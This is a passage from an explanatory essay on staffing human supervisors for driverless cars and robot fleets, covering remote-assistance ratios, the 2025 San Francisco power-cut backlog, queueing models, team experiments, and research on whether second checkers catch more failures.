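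Even that does not show how busy the assistants are, which depends on how often the cars request help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven American companies it questioned refused to disclose how often this happens. As a rough guide, if 70 assistants spent 75 per cent of their time answering requests, they could give each of the 3,000 vehicles about one minute of help per hour.

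The letters that Aurora (2026) and the six other companies sent to Senator Markey do explain why such high ratios are possible. Waymo wrote that an interaction typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a shared pool, and that a car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. In the queue model, this means most requests leave the queue without taking much of anyone's time. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if no answer comes.

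Ratios also go out of date quickly as the software improves. Motional, another of the companies, wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. Waymo reported fewer requests per mile and expected its staffing to change as a result.

Zoox, a competitor of Waymo's, monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. When they are too busy, it offers fewer robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Offering fewer robotaxis matters most for the theory, because a fixed ratio is based on the assumption that a company can only respond to a queue by adding people.

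Chinese regulators were much stricter at first. They long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, a website that reposted an industry newsletter's account. Their reasons included traffic safety and fear of job losses among taxi drivers. They have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, said in early 2025 that it had reached one operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed to reach one for every 30 by the end of that year.

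Waymo's figure of 43 cars per person is weak support for the newsletter's view that it leads its Chinese competitors, unless the companies' staff do the same work. A safety operator who has to watch three cars may be as busy as an assistant who answers occasional requests from 43, but only the operator is likely to notice when a car makes a mistake without flagging any uncertainty.

### The San Francisco power cut

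On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests also jumped and a backlog formed.

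According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park cars or return them to depots.

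The filing does not include the number of requests, but a queue grows very fast once demand exceeds capacity. If requests had arrived at one and a half times the rate at which the assistants could answer them, the backlog would have reached more than 27 minutes' work for the whole team in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended its service. Staffing that left a comfortable margin on an ordinary Saturday would not have prevented that backlog.

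Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stops, since there were fewer vehicles than that in the area.

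The disruption delayed emergency crews as well as passengers. SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026 says that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City officials also complained that Waymo was slow to reply, taking almost an hour in one case. Waymo said the surge in requests had also caused delays on its hotline for emergency crews. At the hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

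Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Waymo's filing largely supports him. The cars did what their designers intended when they were unsure, and each request was reasonable on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and later admitted that they needed to match its current scale.

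Some robotaxis on the blocked streets were blocking other robotaxis, as Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, pointed out. No fan-out formula includes this problem. An assistant who answers a car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until somebody moves the one in front, so taking requests in order of arrival can waste time that a team with a view of the whole street would save.

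Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests or help staff respond sooner. Staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act before the queue gets long. The company can also mark a whole region as having no power, which gives the cars there enough information to send fewer requests.

The grocery company could do the same on a smaller scale. If 12 robots reach the fire brigade's barrier and each sends a separate request, one supervisor needs nine minutes to give 12 identical answers. She needs to answer only once if she can close the street on the map for the whole fleet.

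## How should agents be divided among supervisors?

A supervisor can close a street for 12 robots at once only if she notices that their requests have the same cause, and whether she notices depends partly on who receives the requests. Under fixed assignment, each of the grocery company's four supervisors keeps the same ten robots, so most requests from one district may reach the same person. In a shared pool, any supervisor may serve any robot, so each of the four may see only three of the 12 requests.

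The company can also divide the work by type of problem. In a functional team, one supervisor deals with closed roads for the whole fleet and another with breakdowns. In a divisional team, each supervisor deals with every kind of problem, but only for her own robots. If the robots are all identical, a divisional team is the same as fixed assignment. In a mixed fleet, each member of the team gets a few robots of each type.

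### Why sharing robots should shorten the wait

Suppose two supervisors each have ten robots and the same workload as in the earlier queueing example, with answers that average 45 seconds and fill 75 per cent of their time. With a steady stream of requests, a robot waits 2.25 minutes. If the supervisors share all 20 robots, and whoever is free takes the oldest request, the mean wait becomes

W = S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

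which is 45 seconds × 0.5625/0.4375, or about 0.96 minutes. Neither supervisor works any faster, and both are still busy 75 per cent of the time. The robots wait less because neither supervisor is ever idle while requests pile up for the other. With four supervisors sharing all 40 robots, the wait falls to 23 seconds. Waits are shorter if a waiting robot makes no new requests, but sharing still halves them, from 51 seconds with ten robots each to 25 seconds with 20 robots between two people.

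Sharing helps even more when the work is uneven. If one group of ten robots makes 1.2 requests a minute and the other makes 0.8, the average wait with separate groups doubles to 4.5 minutes. Robots in the busier group wait almost seven minutes, while the other group's supervisor is idle 40 per cent of the time. In a shared queue the average wait is still 0.96 minutes, because the total number of requests hasn't changed.

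*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey) cites a proof that a shared queue is faster on average than separate ones, provided that people answer requests at the same rate in both. Supervisors may be slower with a shared queue. Someone who has followed robot 17 all morning knows what its street looks like, but a colleague who takes its request has to find out first. If this adds six seconds to each answer, both supervisors are busy 85 per cent of the time and robots wait 2.2 minutes, almost as long as with separate groups.

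### Two people and 24 robots

Experiments have not shown a clear gain from having supervisors share agents instead of dividing them up. Most of the evidence comes from simulated searches for disaster victims, in which pairs of people supervised 24 robots, either 12 each or all 24 together. In Lee and colleagues' 2009 experiment, people told each robot where to drive. Pairs with 12 robots each searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared, but found no more victims. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) also tested robots that planned their own paths. Automatic planning improved performance, but sharing the robots did not significantly change it.

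Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, gave a similar task to 24 pairs, most of them strangers. The robots drove themselves, while people watched the camera images, marked victims on a map and sometimes steered a robot by hand. Over three 25-minute sessions, pairs who shared the robots did not differ significantly from pairs who divided them in how many victims they found or missed. The pairs who shared talked more (an average of 178 seconds per session, against 53), spent less time steering and rated their workload lower, especially the effort and frustration.

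The p value of 0.042 overstates the evidence for a lower workload, because the test treated 144 ratings as independent when they came from only 24 pairs, who gave six each. Still, other results fit the idea that partners helped each other. In pairs who shared the robots, one partner tended to find many more victims than the other, yet the higher of the two partners' workload ratings was lower than in pairs who divided the robots. Gao and colleagues suggest that the better searcher took over some of the other partner's work.

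None of these searches tested the queueing argument well. A delivery robot at a closed road asks for help and waits, but the search robots did not report victims, so somebody had to notice each victim in a camera image before the robot drove on. In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien had expected sharing to help most when robots got stuck and needed assistance. But the robots that planned their own paths covered just as much ground without assistance, so there was almost no queue to share. The number of victims was also fixed, so a pair that worked faster soon had fewer left to find.

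Wang and colleagues also studied how 30 pairs organised themselves when each pair shared 24 robots and had no instructions for dividing the work. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups, and seven settled on neither approach. The pairs that shared control found more victims and marked their positions more accurately, but also missed more of the victims who appeared on camera.

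The robots' automation, rather than sharing, may explain these results. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own paths, compared with three of the 12 pairs who split their robots, and pairs with self-planning robots differed from the rest in the same three ways. When Wang and colleagues took the automation into account, joint pairs still found more victims relative to the area they searched, but this was the only advantage that remained. Sharing also caused confusion. Pairs who shared robots deleted nearly half of the marks they made, compared with about 16 per cent for people who had their own robots.

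The queueing argument also assumes that both supervisors are equally fast and willing. Gao and colleagues dropped this assumption in a computer simulation based on data from their 24 pairs, where they made one supervisor up to six times slower than the other. When the two had separate robots, the slower one worked about three times as long as her partner and got no help. When they shared robots, she worked about 1.5 times as long, and slowing her down increased the number of missed victims less than it did with separate robots.

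Gao and colleagues then simulated a supervisor who sometimes ignored the queue for five seconds when she was free. In a shared pool, her partner did more of the work. Fixed assignment now divided the work more fairly than sharing if victims appeared evenly among the robots. Sharing was fairer only when one half of the fleet found many more victims than the other. The simulation matched the experiment's results, but this does not independently confirm it, because they had used the same experiment to set its parameters.

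### Specialists and generalists

A company with a mixed fleet can choose between specialist and generalist supervisors. *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* (Cummings and Mekdeci, 2009) tested both on a simulated rescue mission, and *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey) later reanalysed the results. Ten three-person teams each supervised nine vehicles: three scouts, three that dropped aid and three that were armed. In each session, 16 unidentified "contacts" appeared on a map. The team had to send a scout to each contact to find out whether it was friendly, and a second vehicle to drop aid or destroy it.

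Each person supervised all three vehicles of one type in the functional version and one vehicle of each type in the divisional version. Contacts appeared every 30 seconds in some sessions and in two bursts in others, and every team tried all four combinations of structure and timing. The main measure was the average time from a contact's appearance to the end of the task.

Functional teams were faster overall, and did better when contacts appeared regularly. Divisional teams did better when contacts came in bursts, but it is unclear from the paper whether they beat the functional teams or only improved on their own results with regular arrivals. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study of military command teams in which functional teams did better in predictable conditions and divisional teams did better in uncertain ones.

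The direction of these results is better established than their size or reliability, because the published statistics contradict each other. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and a larger F means a smaller p. For the overall difference between the two structures, the chapter gives F(1, 24) = 1.484 and p < 0.01, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.24, which is not significant. For the interaction between structure and arrivals, it gives F(1, 24) = 10.47 and p = 0.04, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.004. Swapping the two F values would correct the first result but not the second. Gao and Cummings (2014), in *Barriers to Robust and Effective Human-Agent Teamwork*, describe the same pattern of results without giving these figures.

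The reanalysis helps explain why the divisional teams were slow. They sent two vehicles to the same contact an average of 16.65 times per session, compared with 9.75 in functional teams. Two people in a divisional team also tried to start the same task an average of 3.4 times, which never happened in functional teams.

In one session, a team member called Charlie sent vehicles to four contacts that his colleagues had already claimed. All three of his vehicles ended up idle, while another contact had no vehicle. In another exchange, two people claimed the same contact, and the third, whom nobody had made leader, told one of them to take a different one. In teams that sent more messages, contacts waited less time for a vehicle, but these teams did not finish significantly faster.

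Gao and Cummings explain the duplication with a rule. Each person estimates how far every teammate's nearest idle vehicle is from the contact, and takes the task if her own seems closest. If Alpha's is four kilometres away and Bravo's is three, Bravo should take the task. But if Alpha wrongly believes that Bravo's vehicles are all busy, both will take it. The rule can also leave a contact unattended if each person believes that somebody else's vehicle is closer.

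These teams had divided the vehicles but not the contacts, which anyone could claim. At the grocery company, each request would come from a robot that already had a supervisor, so a divisional team would have much less opportunity to duplicate work. A shared pool would duplicate work as the teams in the experiment did, unless the software sent each request to only one person. In a later experiment, Gao and colleagues reduced the duplication by marking claimed contacts on everyone's map.

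Functional teams avoid most of these conflicts, but their members cannot easily help one another. In this experiment, dropping aid took about 35 seconds on average, identifying a contact took 13, and destroying one took 14. If half the contacts were friendly, the person with the aid vehicles would have had more than four and a half minutes of aid drops in a session, while the person with the armed vehicles would have had less than two minutes of destroying contacts. The second person could not have taken over any aid drops, because the armed vehicles could not carry them out.

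Specialists also lose the benefit of a shared queue, because each has her own. In the earlier example, two specialists with equal numbers of requests would have to cut their average answer time from 45 to 37 seconds to match the wait in a two-person pool. That seems achievable if the work needs different skills, but less likely if every request is a version of "may I cross?"

Clear roles also helped in an experiment on defending a simulated base with several unmanned vehicles. Each of the 24 participants worked with one partner, either another person or software. In the operator-driven structure, the participant supervised the partner's work. In the role-driven structure, the two worked as teammates with their own roles. The role-driven structure led to better performance on every measure and a lower workload.

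The experiment found no difference in performance whether the partner was human or software, although people communicated more with human partners and rated them higher for trust and reliability. Each group had so few participants that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### What a second person adds

Giving the same robots to more people does not necessarily get more done. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo) compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs. Most pairs were married couples, and the rest were friends. Some participants used six robots to search buildings for bombs. Others also had eight robots that could clear mines outdoors.

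| Average found in 20 minutes | One person | Pair, in total | Pair, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, when there were no mines | 5.0 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Mines | 28 | 30.5 | 15.3 |

A second person therefore added only two bombs or two and a half mines. The difference in bombs found per person was not statistically significant. Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gains to the task. With only five buildings to search for bombs, extra activity soon stopped helping, which they call task saturation. Most of the mines were near the entrances, and once people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less, which they call task diffusion.

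The pairs did have more attention to spare. When there were mines as well as bombs, people in pairs answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone. They also reported less mental work and time pressure. On both versions of the task, though, each person in a pair controlled over 35 per cent fewer robots than someone working alone. A company might be happy to pay for the extra supervisors if it wants somebody to notice a robot with a dragging wheel.

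Whetten and colleagues used another simulation to estimate how much spare attention helps. Two supervisors with five robots each outperformed one supervisor with ten, even after the simulation deducted 20 per cent from the pair's results to account for communication. The pair could attend to a robot before its performance fell to the minimum acceptable level. However, this result depends on the assumption that a robot keeps doing better with extra attention, up to some maximum. A delivery robot that is driving normally gains nothing if its supervisor interrupts it.

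The experiment also gives some evidence for specialisation. Nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one partner concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. Whetten and colleagues measured specialisation by how many more robots of a given type one partner controlled than the other. For mine-clearing robots, this difference correlated at 0.89 with the number of mines the pair found. For bombs, the correlation was −0.04.

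Each pair did only one version of the task, so the correlation of 0.89 probably comes from about eight pairs. That gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.98, so the association is unlikely to be pure chance, but it could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. The correlation for bombs is near zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Even a precise correlation would not show that specialising caused pairs to find more mines. A person who was good with the mine-clearing robots may have chosen to use more of them. The specialisation score also depends on how many robots were running. A pair in which one person runs six and the other none scores six, while a pair in which each runs one scores zero. The first pair would probably find more mines because it has six robots working instead of two.

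The partner who found more mines in each pair averaged 26, and the other averaged four. People working alone averaged 28 while also looking for bombs. Specialising may have avoided duplicated effort, but the specialists were no better at finding mines than people who had to do everything. To test whether specialisation helps, researchers would have to choose at random which pairs are assigned roles and which are forbidden to specialise.

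### Choosing a division for the work

A shared pool, like that of Waymo's remote assistants, suits short, similar requests that a person can answer without knowing what happened earlier. Fixed assignment suits work in which someone has to follow a developing situation, as air traffic controllers do in their sectors. The experiments can't show how much familiarity with an area helps, because most participants were students or other novices who supervised robots for about an hour, too little time to learn things like which streets flood.

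The grocery company could measure how long supervisors take to help a colleague's robots compared with their own. If the times are about the same, it should let supervisors share robots. If sharing adds six seconds to every answer, a pool of all four supervisors would still cut the average wait from 2.25 minutes to about one minute. If it adds ten seconds, the average wait would be about the same as with separate groups, but sharing would still help when one district was much busier than another.

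Some of the pairs who shared 24 robots divided them at the start, by number or location, but could still help each other when the plan stopped working. The company could similarly give each supervisor a home district and, if a request waited 20 seconds, pass it to whoever was free. Most robots would then stay with someone who knew their streets, and a burst of requests in one district would not overwhelm a single person. None of these experiments tested such a rule, so the 20 seconds would be a guess to adjust in practice.

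Specialists make more sense for work that needs different skills and arrives at a steady rate. Repairing a robot's software takes different skills from approving a crossing, and a long repair would hold up many short requests if the same person did both. The company would still need a second person who could do repairs, because otherwise they would stop whenever the specialist took a break.

Requests with a shared cause need to be handled differently from unrelated ones. If 12 robots stop at the same barrier, four available supervisors can answer them much faster than one, and the last robot waits only about 90 seconds. But each supervisor has to work out what is happening in the street, and they may reach different decisions. Software that groups requests by location could send all 12 to one supervisor, who could then close the street to robots while the others handle the rest of the fleet.

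## Does a second supervisor catch more failures?

When a supervisor closes or reopens a street for the whole fleet, a mistake affects every robot. The grocery company could have a colleague check such decisions. Safety researchers call this human redundancy, where two or more people do the same checking task so that one catches what another misses. For example, two radiologists may read the same mammogram, or two nurses may calculate the same dose.

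### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose a supervisor catches 70 per cent of the crossings that a robot should not make. A colleague of equal skill checks the same crossings, and his misses have nothing to do with hers. Both then miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, so together they catch 91 per cent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same example and adds a third person, who brings the total to 97.3 per cent. If n independent people each catch a share p, the team catches

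1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

People may try less hard when they share a task. Suppose a supervisor would catch 80 per cent of failures alone but only 60 per cent in a pair. If their misses are independent, the two together catch 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, so doubling the staff gains only four percentage points. If each one's catch rate fell below about 55 per cent, the pair would do worse than one supervisor alone.

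Even the 84 per cent assumes that the two people's misses are unrelated. Two supervisors who look at the same camera image will both overlook a barrier just outside the frame. If each catches a share q, and their misses have a correlation of r, the probability that both miss is

(1 − q)² + r × q(1 − q)

If each supervisor catches 60 per cent of failures (q) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.25, both miss 22 per cent. Together they catch 78 per cent, which is less than one careful person would. A second supervisor who checked the city's list of closures instead of the camera would be less likely to miss the same failures as the first.

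A second supervisor also adds false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 crossings are dangerous, and each supervisor catches 70 per cent of those but wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the safe ones. One supervisor stops seven dangerous crossings and about 50 safe ones. If either of two independent supervisors can stop a robot, they stop about nine dangerous crossings and 97 safe ones. If the robot stops only when both object, they stop about five dangerous crossings, fewer than the seven that one supervisor stops alone.

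### Why more people can make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He took the theory of backup parts from engineering and looked for cases where it fails when the parts are people.

An added part can disable all the others, which engineers call a common-mode error. An extra aircraft engine might keep a plane in the air, but it might also catch fire and destroy the rest. Similarly, an extra guard might secretly work for the attackers.

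People may also put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it, which Sagan calls social shirking. This can happen with guards because they know they have colleagues, but not with engines.

An organisation that feels safer may also take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather weakened both rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket. Managers at the booster's manufacturer had wanted to postpone the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. Similarly, the grocery company might add a second checker and then let its robots attempt crossings it used to forbid.

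Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the assumed 15-point drop. He instead tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. The table shows the team's effectiveness under each rule, calculated with the formula for independent checkers.

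| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, a third guard makes the site slightly less secure and a sixth leaves it undefended. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think each guard becomes useless once there are more than a handful. Under the gentlest rule, extra guards keep helping but soon add very little. Under all three rules, the second guard adds the most.

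Bunn also points out that extra people can make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. He says no public data existed on how effectiveness changes with the number of guards, and suggests collecting it from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

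In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made security worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated those errors. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains from adding guards. However, the simulation was built mostly from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows how these effects could interact, but not how strong they are in a real guard force.

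### Two people who monitor at the same time

Psychologists usually call shirking "social loafing", which means putting less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. One explanation is that people put effort into shared work only to the extent that they expect it to affect a result they value. That makes loafing likely in monitoring, because one diligent person can often do all the checks.

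In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) of the Technische Universität Berlin directly tested whether a second supervisor catches more failures. Their 36 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant control room, where they ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes.

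Some participants did all of this alone. The rest ordered chemicals and changed coolant alone but shared the monitoring with a partner, who sat behind a screen. They knew that only the team's result would count, and neither could see what the other had checked. People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner fully checked 85 each. Those with a partner also checked slightly less as the session went on, whereas people working alone checked slightly more.

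Pairs checked an average of 125 diagnoses, counting those checked by either partner or both. This was about 13 more than one person checked alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. The averages suggest that loafing removed only roughly half of the benefit, since two independent people who each checked as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137 diagnoses, a gain of 25. The experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of 13 from no gain. It also measured only checking, because the automation never failed.

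Other experiments in the series did include failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), people who shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures than people who monitored alone. The effect was smaller among people who expected feedback afterwards on their own performance.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, followed up that result in two experiments. People who shared the task and expected to be told only the team's result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even together they did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback checked about as often as those working alone and found about as many failures, and two of them together did better than one person. The feedback came only after the experiment, so expecting it was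 enough to make the difference.

This result is the most useful in the series for a company because the remedy is cheap. If a pair's log records only that "the team" approved a crossing, nobody can tell how much of the checking each person did. The company can record each person's answer separately and tell both people that someone will review them. Nobody has shown that this still works after months of routine, when staff have learned how often anyone reviews their answers.

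American researchers had already found no benefit from a second person in a simulated cockpit. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people flying alone. Crews were as likely as solo participants to miss problems that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. The experiment, detailed in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, had 48 crews and 48 solo participants, all students. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments on the screen contradicted. Participants knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

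On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If both members of a crew had watched independently and each had missed 1.85 events, the crew should have missed only about 0.6. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment did not measure how hard each person looked, so loafing is only one possible reason the crews did no better. The co-pilots may instead have been busy with the multiplication, or noticed something and said nothing.

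### One check after another

Two people can also check in turn. The second check is blinded if the second person can't see what the first one found, and nonblinded if they can. For example, a colleague who checks robot 17's crossing after seeing it marked "safe" is making a nonblinded check.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded checks in experiments where people inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. According to Cymek's summary, neither person loafed when the check was blinded. In the nonblinded version, the second person saw the results of a very reliable partner. She checked much less and found fewer defects, and she put no more effort into the tasks that were hers alone. In both versions, two people together still found more defects than one person alone.

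In a 2024 study, Cymek tested whether this held for people who had nothing else to do. Participants searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. They had to move a small sharpening window across each image with the mouse, so Cymek could record how long they searched and how much of the image they uncovered.

In the blinded experiment, which had 60 participants, those who believed they were part of a team searched for as long as those working alone. Each block of 80 images contained nine targets. A person working alone found 3.58 of them on average, and a team found 6.38, or 71 per cent. Two people searching independently at the solo detection rate would have found about 64 per cent. Teams made more false alarms over the whole session (3.0 compared with 1.6), but the increase was small relative to the roughly 11 additional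 targets they found.

However, Cymek formed the teams by combining the results of people who had worked separately. Their misses were therefore bound to be more independent than those of colleagues who talk to each other and learned the job from the same trainer. Teams also spent almost twice as long on each image. The experiment doesn't show whether one person who took twice as long would have found just as many targets.

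In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from their partner but were placed by a script, which marked every target in the first three blocks and none in the last. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, and made far fewer false alarms than either group. In the last block, they found about as many targets as people working alone (3.05 and 3.21 of nine), so having had a reliable partner did not make them noticeably worse at finding what that partner missed. First inspectors, who knew somebody would see their work, tended to search longer than people working alone, but the difference was not quite significant.

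Team results were nearly the same in both experiments. But Cymek also calculated the nonblinded team score by combining the results of people who never worked together, and in the last block the second inspector saw no marks from anyone. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a real pair would do if the first person marked some targets and missed others.

In the experiments on simultaneous monitoring, people loafed even though they could not see their partners' checks, so hiding the first answer cannot fully prevent loafing. The difficulty of the task may also matter. People loaf less when they think their contribution is needed, and a faint letter is hard enough to find that a second search plainly helps. Opening two readings to confirm a diagnosis is easy, as is approving most road crossings, so people may feel less needed in those tasks. Cymek also suggests that people loaf more when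 other tasks compete for their attention, but no experiment has yet varied only the competing tasks.

The first checker's reliability also affects how well the second person checks. In a 1997 study of document checking that Cymek describes, people spent less time and missed more errors when someone very reliable had checked the document before them, but not when the first checker was less reliable. A shift leader who always has her best supervisor check first may therefore get the least benefit from the second check.

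Double checks have had mixed results in hospitals. Cymek cites mammography studies in which a second radiologist found slightly more cancers, others that found no difference, and one in which false alarms outweighed the gain. In one Dutch study, blinded reading found slightly more cancers than nonblinded reading but also raised slightly more false alarms. Interviews with hospital staff about double-checking medicines suggest that the second person may also defer to a senior colleague.

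### A machine as one of the two checkers

Supervisors already share checking with the machine they supervise, since a robot assesses the road before it requests permission to cross. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people make less effort when they share a task with a robot. Forty-two students inspected images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five.

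People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. The reported p value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which assumes that any difference will be in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the result needs repeating with more people.

Both groups searched for about the same time, uncovered about the same area, and said they had tried equally hard. Cymek and colleagues think that people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but took in less of what they saw. If that is right, a logged ten-second view of a camera image is poor evidence that the supervisor checked it.

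The robot and the person still did better together than the person alone. In the final quarter the robot marked 19 of 24 defects. With the 3.3 that people added, the pair would have found about 93 per cent, provided that nobody removed a correct mark, compared with about 80 per cent for people working alone. But working with the robot made people worse at catching its mistakes. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, call it "algorithmic loafing" when people follow a machine's recommendations without thinking them through.

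A much larger test was a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Swedish breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, AI software determined whether one radiologist or two should read them, and also helped with detection.

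Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that screening by AI and often only one radiologist caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists also had less reading to do with AI.

The number of harmful misses the software prevented is less clear. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Combined with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Only about 0.2 of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women would have come to light before the next screening. Finding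 the others early may still help those women, and the AI group had fewer invasive cancers between screenings.

The trial and the circuit-board experiment are compatible because they measured different things. The trial measured what the whole system found, including everything the software flagged. The experiment covered only defects that the machine had missed. A company that replaces one of two supervisors with software could improve its overall results and still have nobody who reliably notices when the software is wrong.

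### The missing operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator had been looking at her phone. Uber used to put two people in each test car, one at the wheel and one in the passenger seat to record how the system behaved, but had removed the second some months before the crash.

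The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the operator's distraction was the immediate cause and that Uber had done too little about complacency. It also found that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do and taken away a safeguard. Uber put two people in each car again when it resumed road tests in December 2018.

One crash is not enough to tell whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg. The second operator's main job was to record events, so they might have been looking at a screen at the wrong moment. But from the next seat, they would have seen the first operator's phone. In the Berlin experiments, people did their share when they expected someone to learn how they had performed. A colleague in the car may have a similar effect, even without watching the road.

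### When the law requires two people

The EU's AI Act requires a second person in at least one case, when a system identifies people at a distance from biometric data, such as by picking out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027.

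The word "separately" suggests two checks instead of one joint decision, but the article doesn't require the organisation to hide the first person's answer from the second. The Act's preamble says that one of the two may be the person who operates the system, and that recording both verifications automatically in the system's logs can be enough. Such a log would show what each person contributed, which should discourage loafing if anyone reads it. But both people would still start from the same suggested match, and both may see a resemblance because the suggestion led them to look for one.

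### What a second check would cost the grocery company

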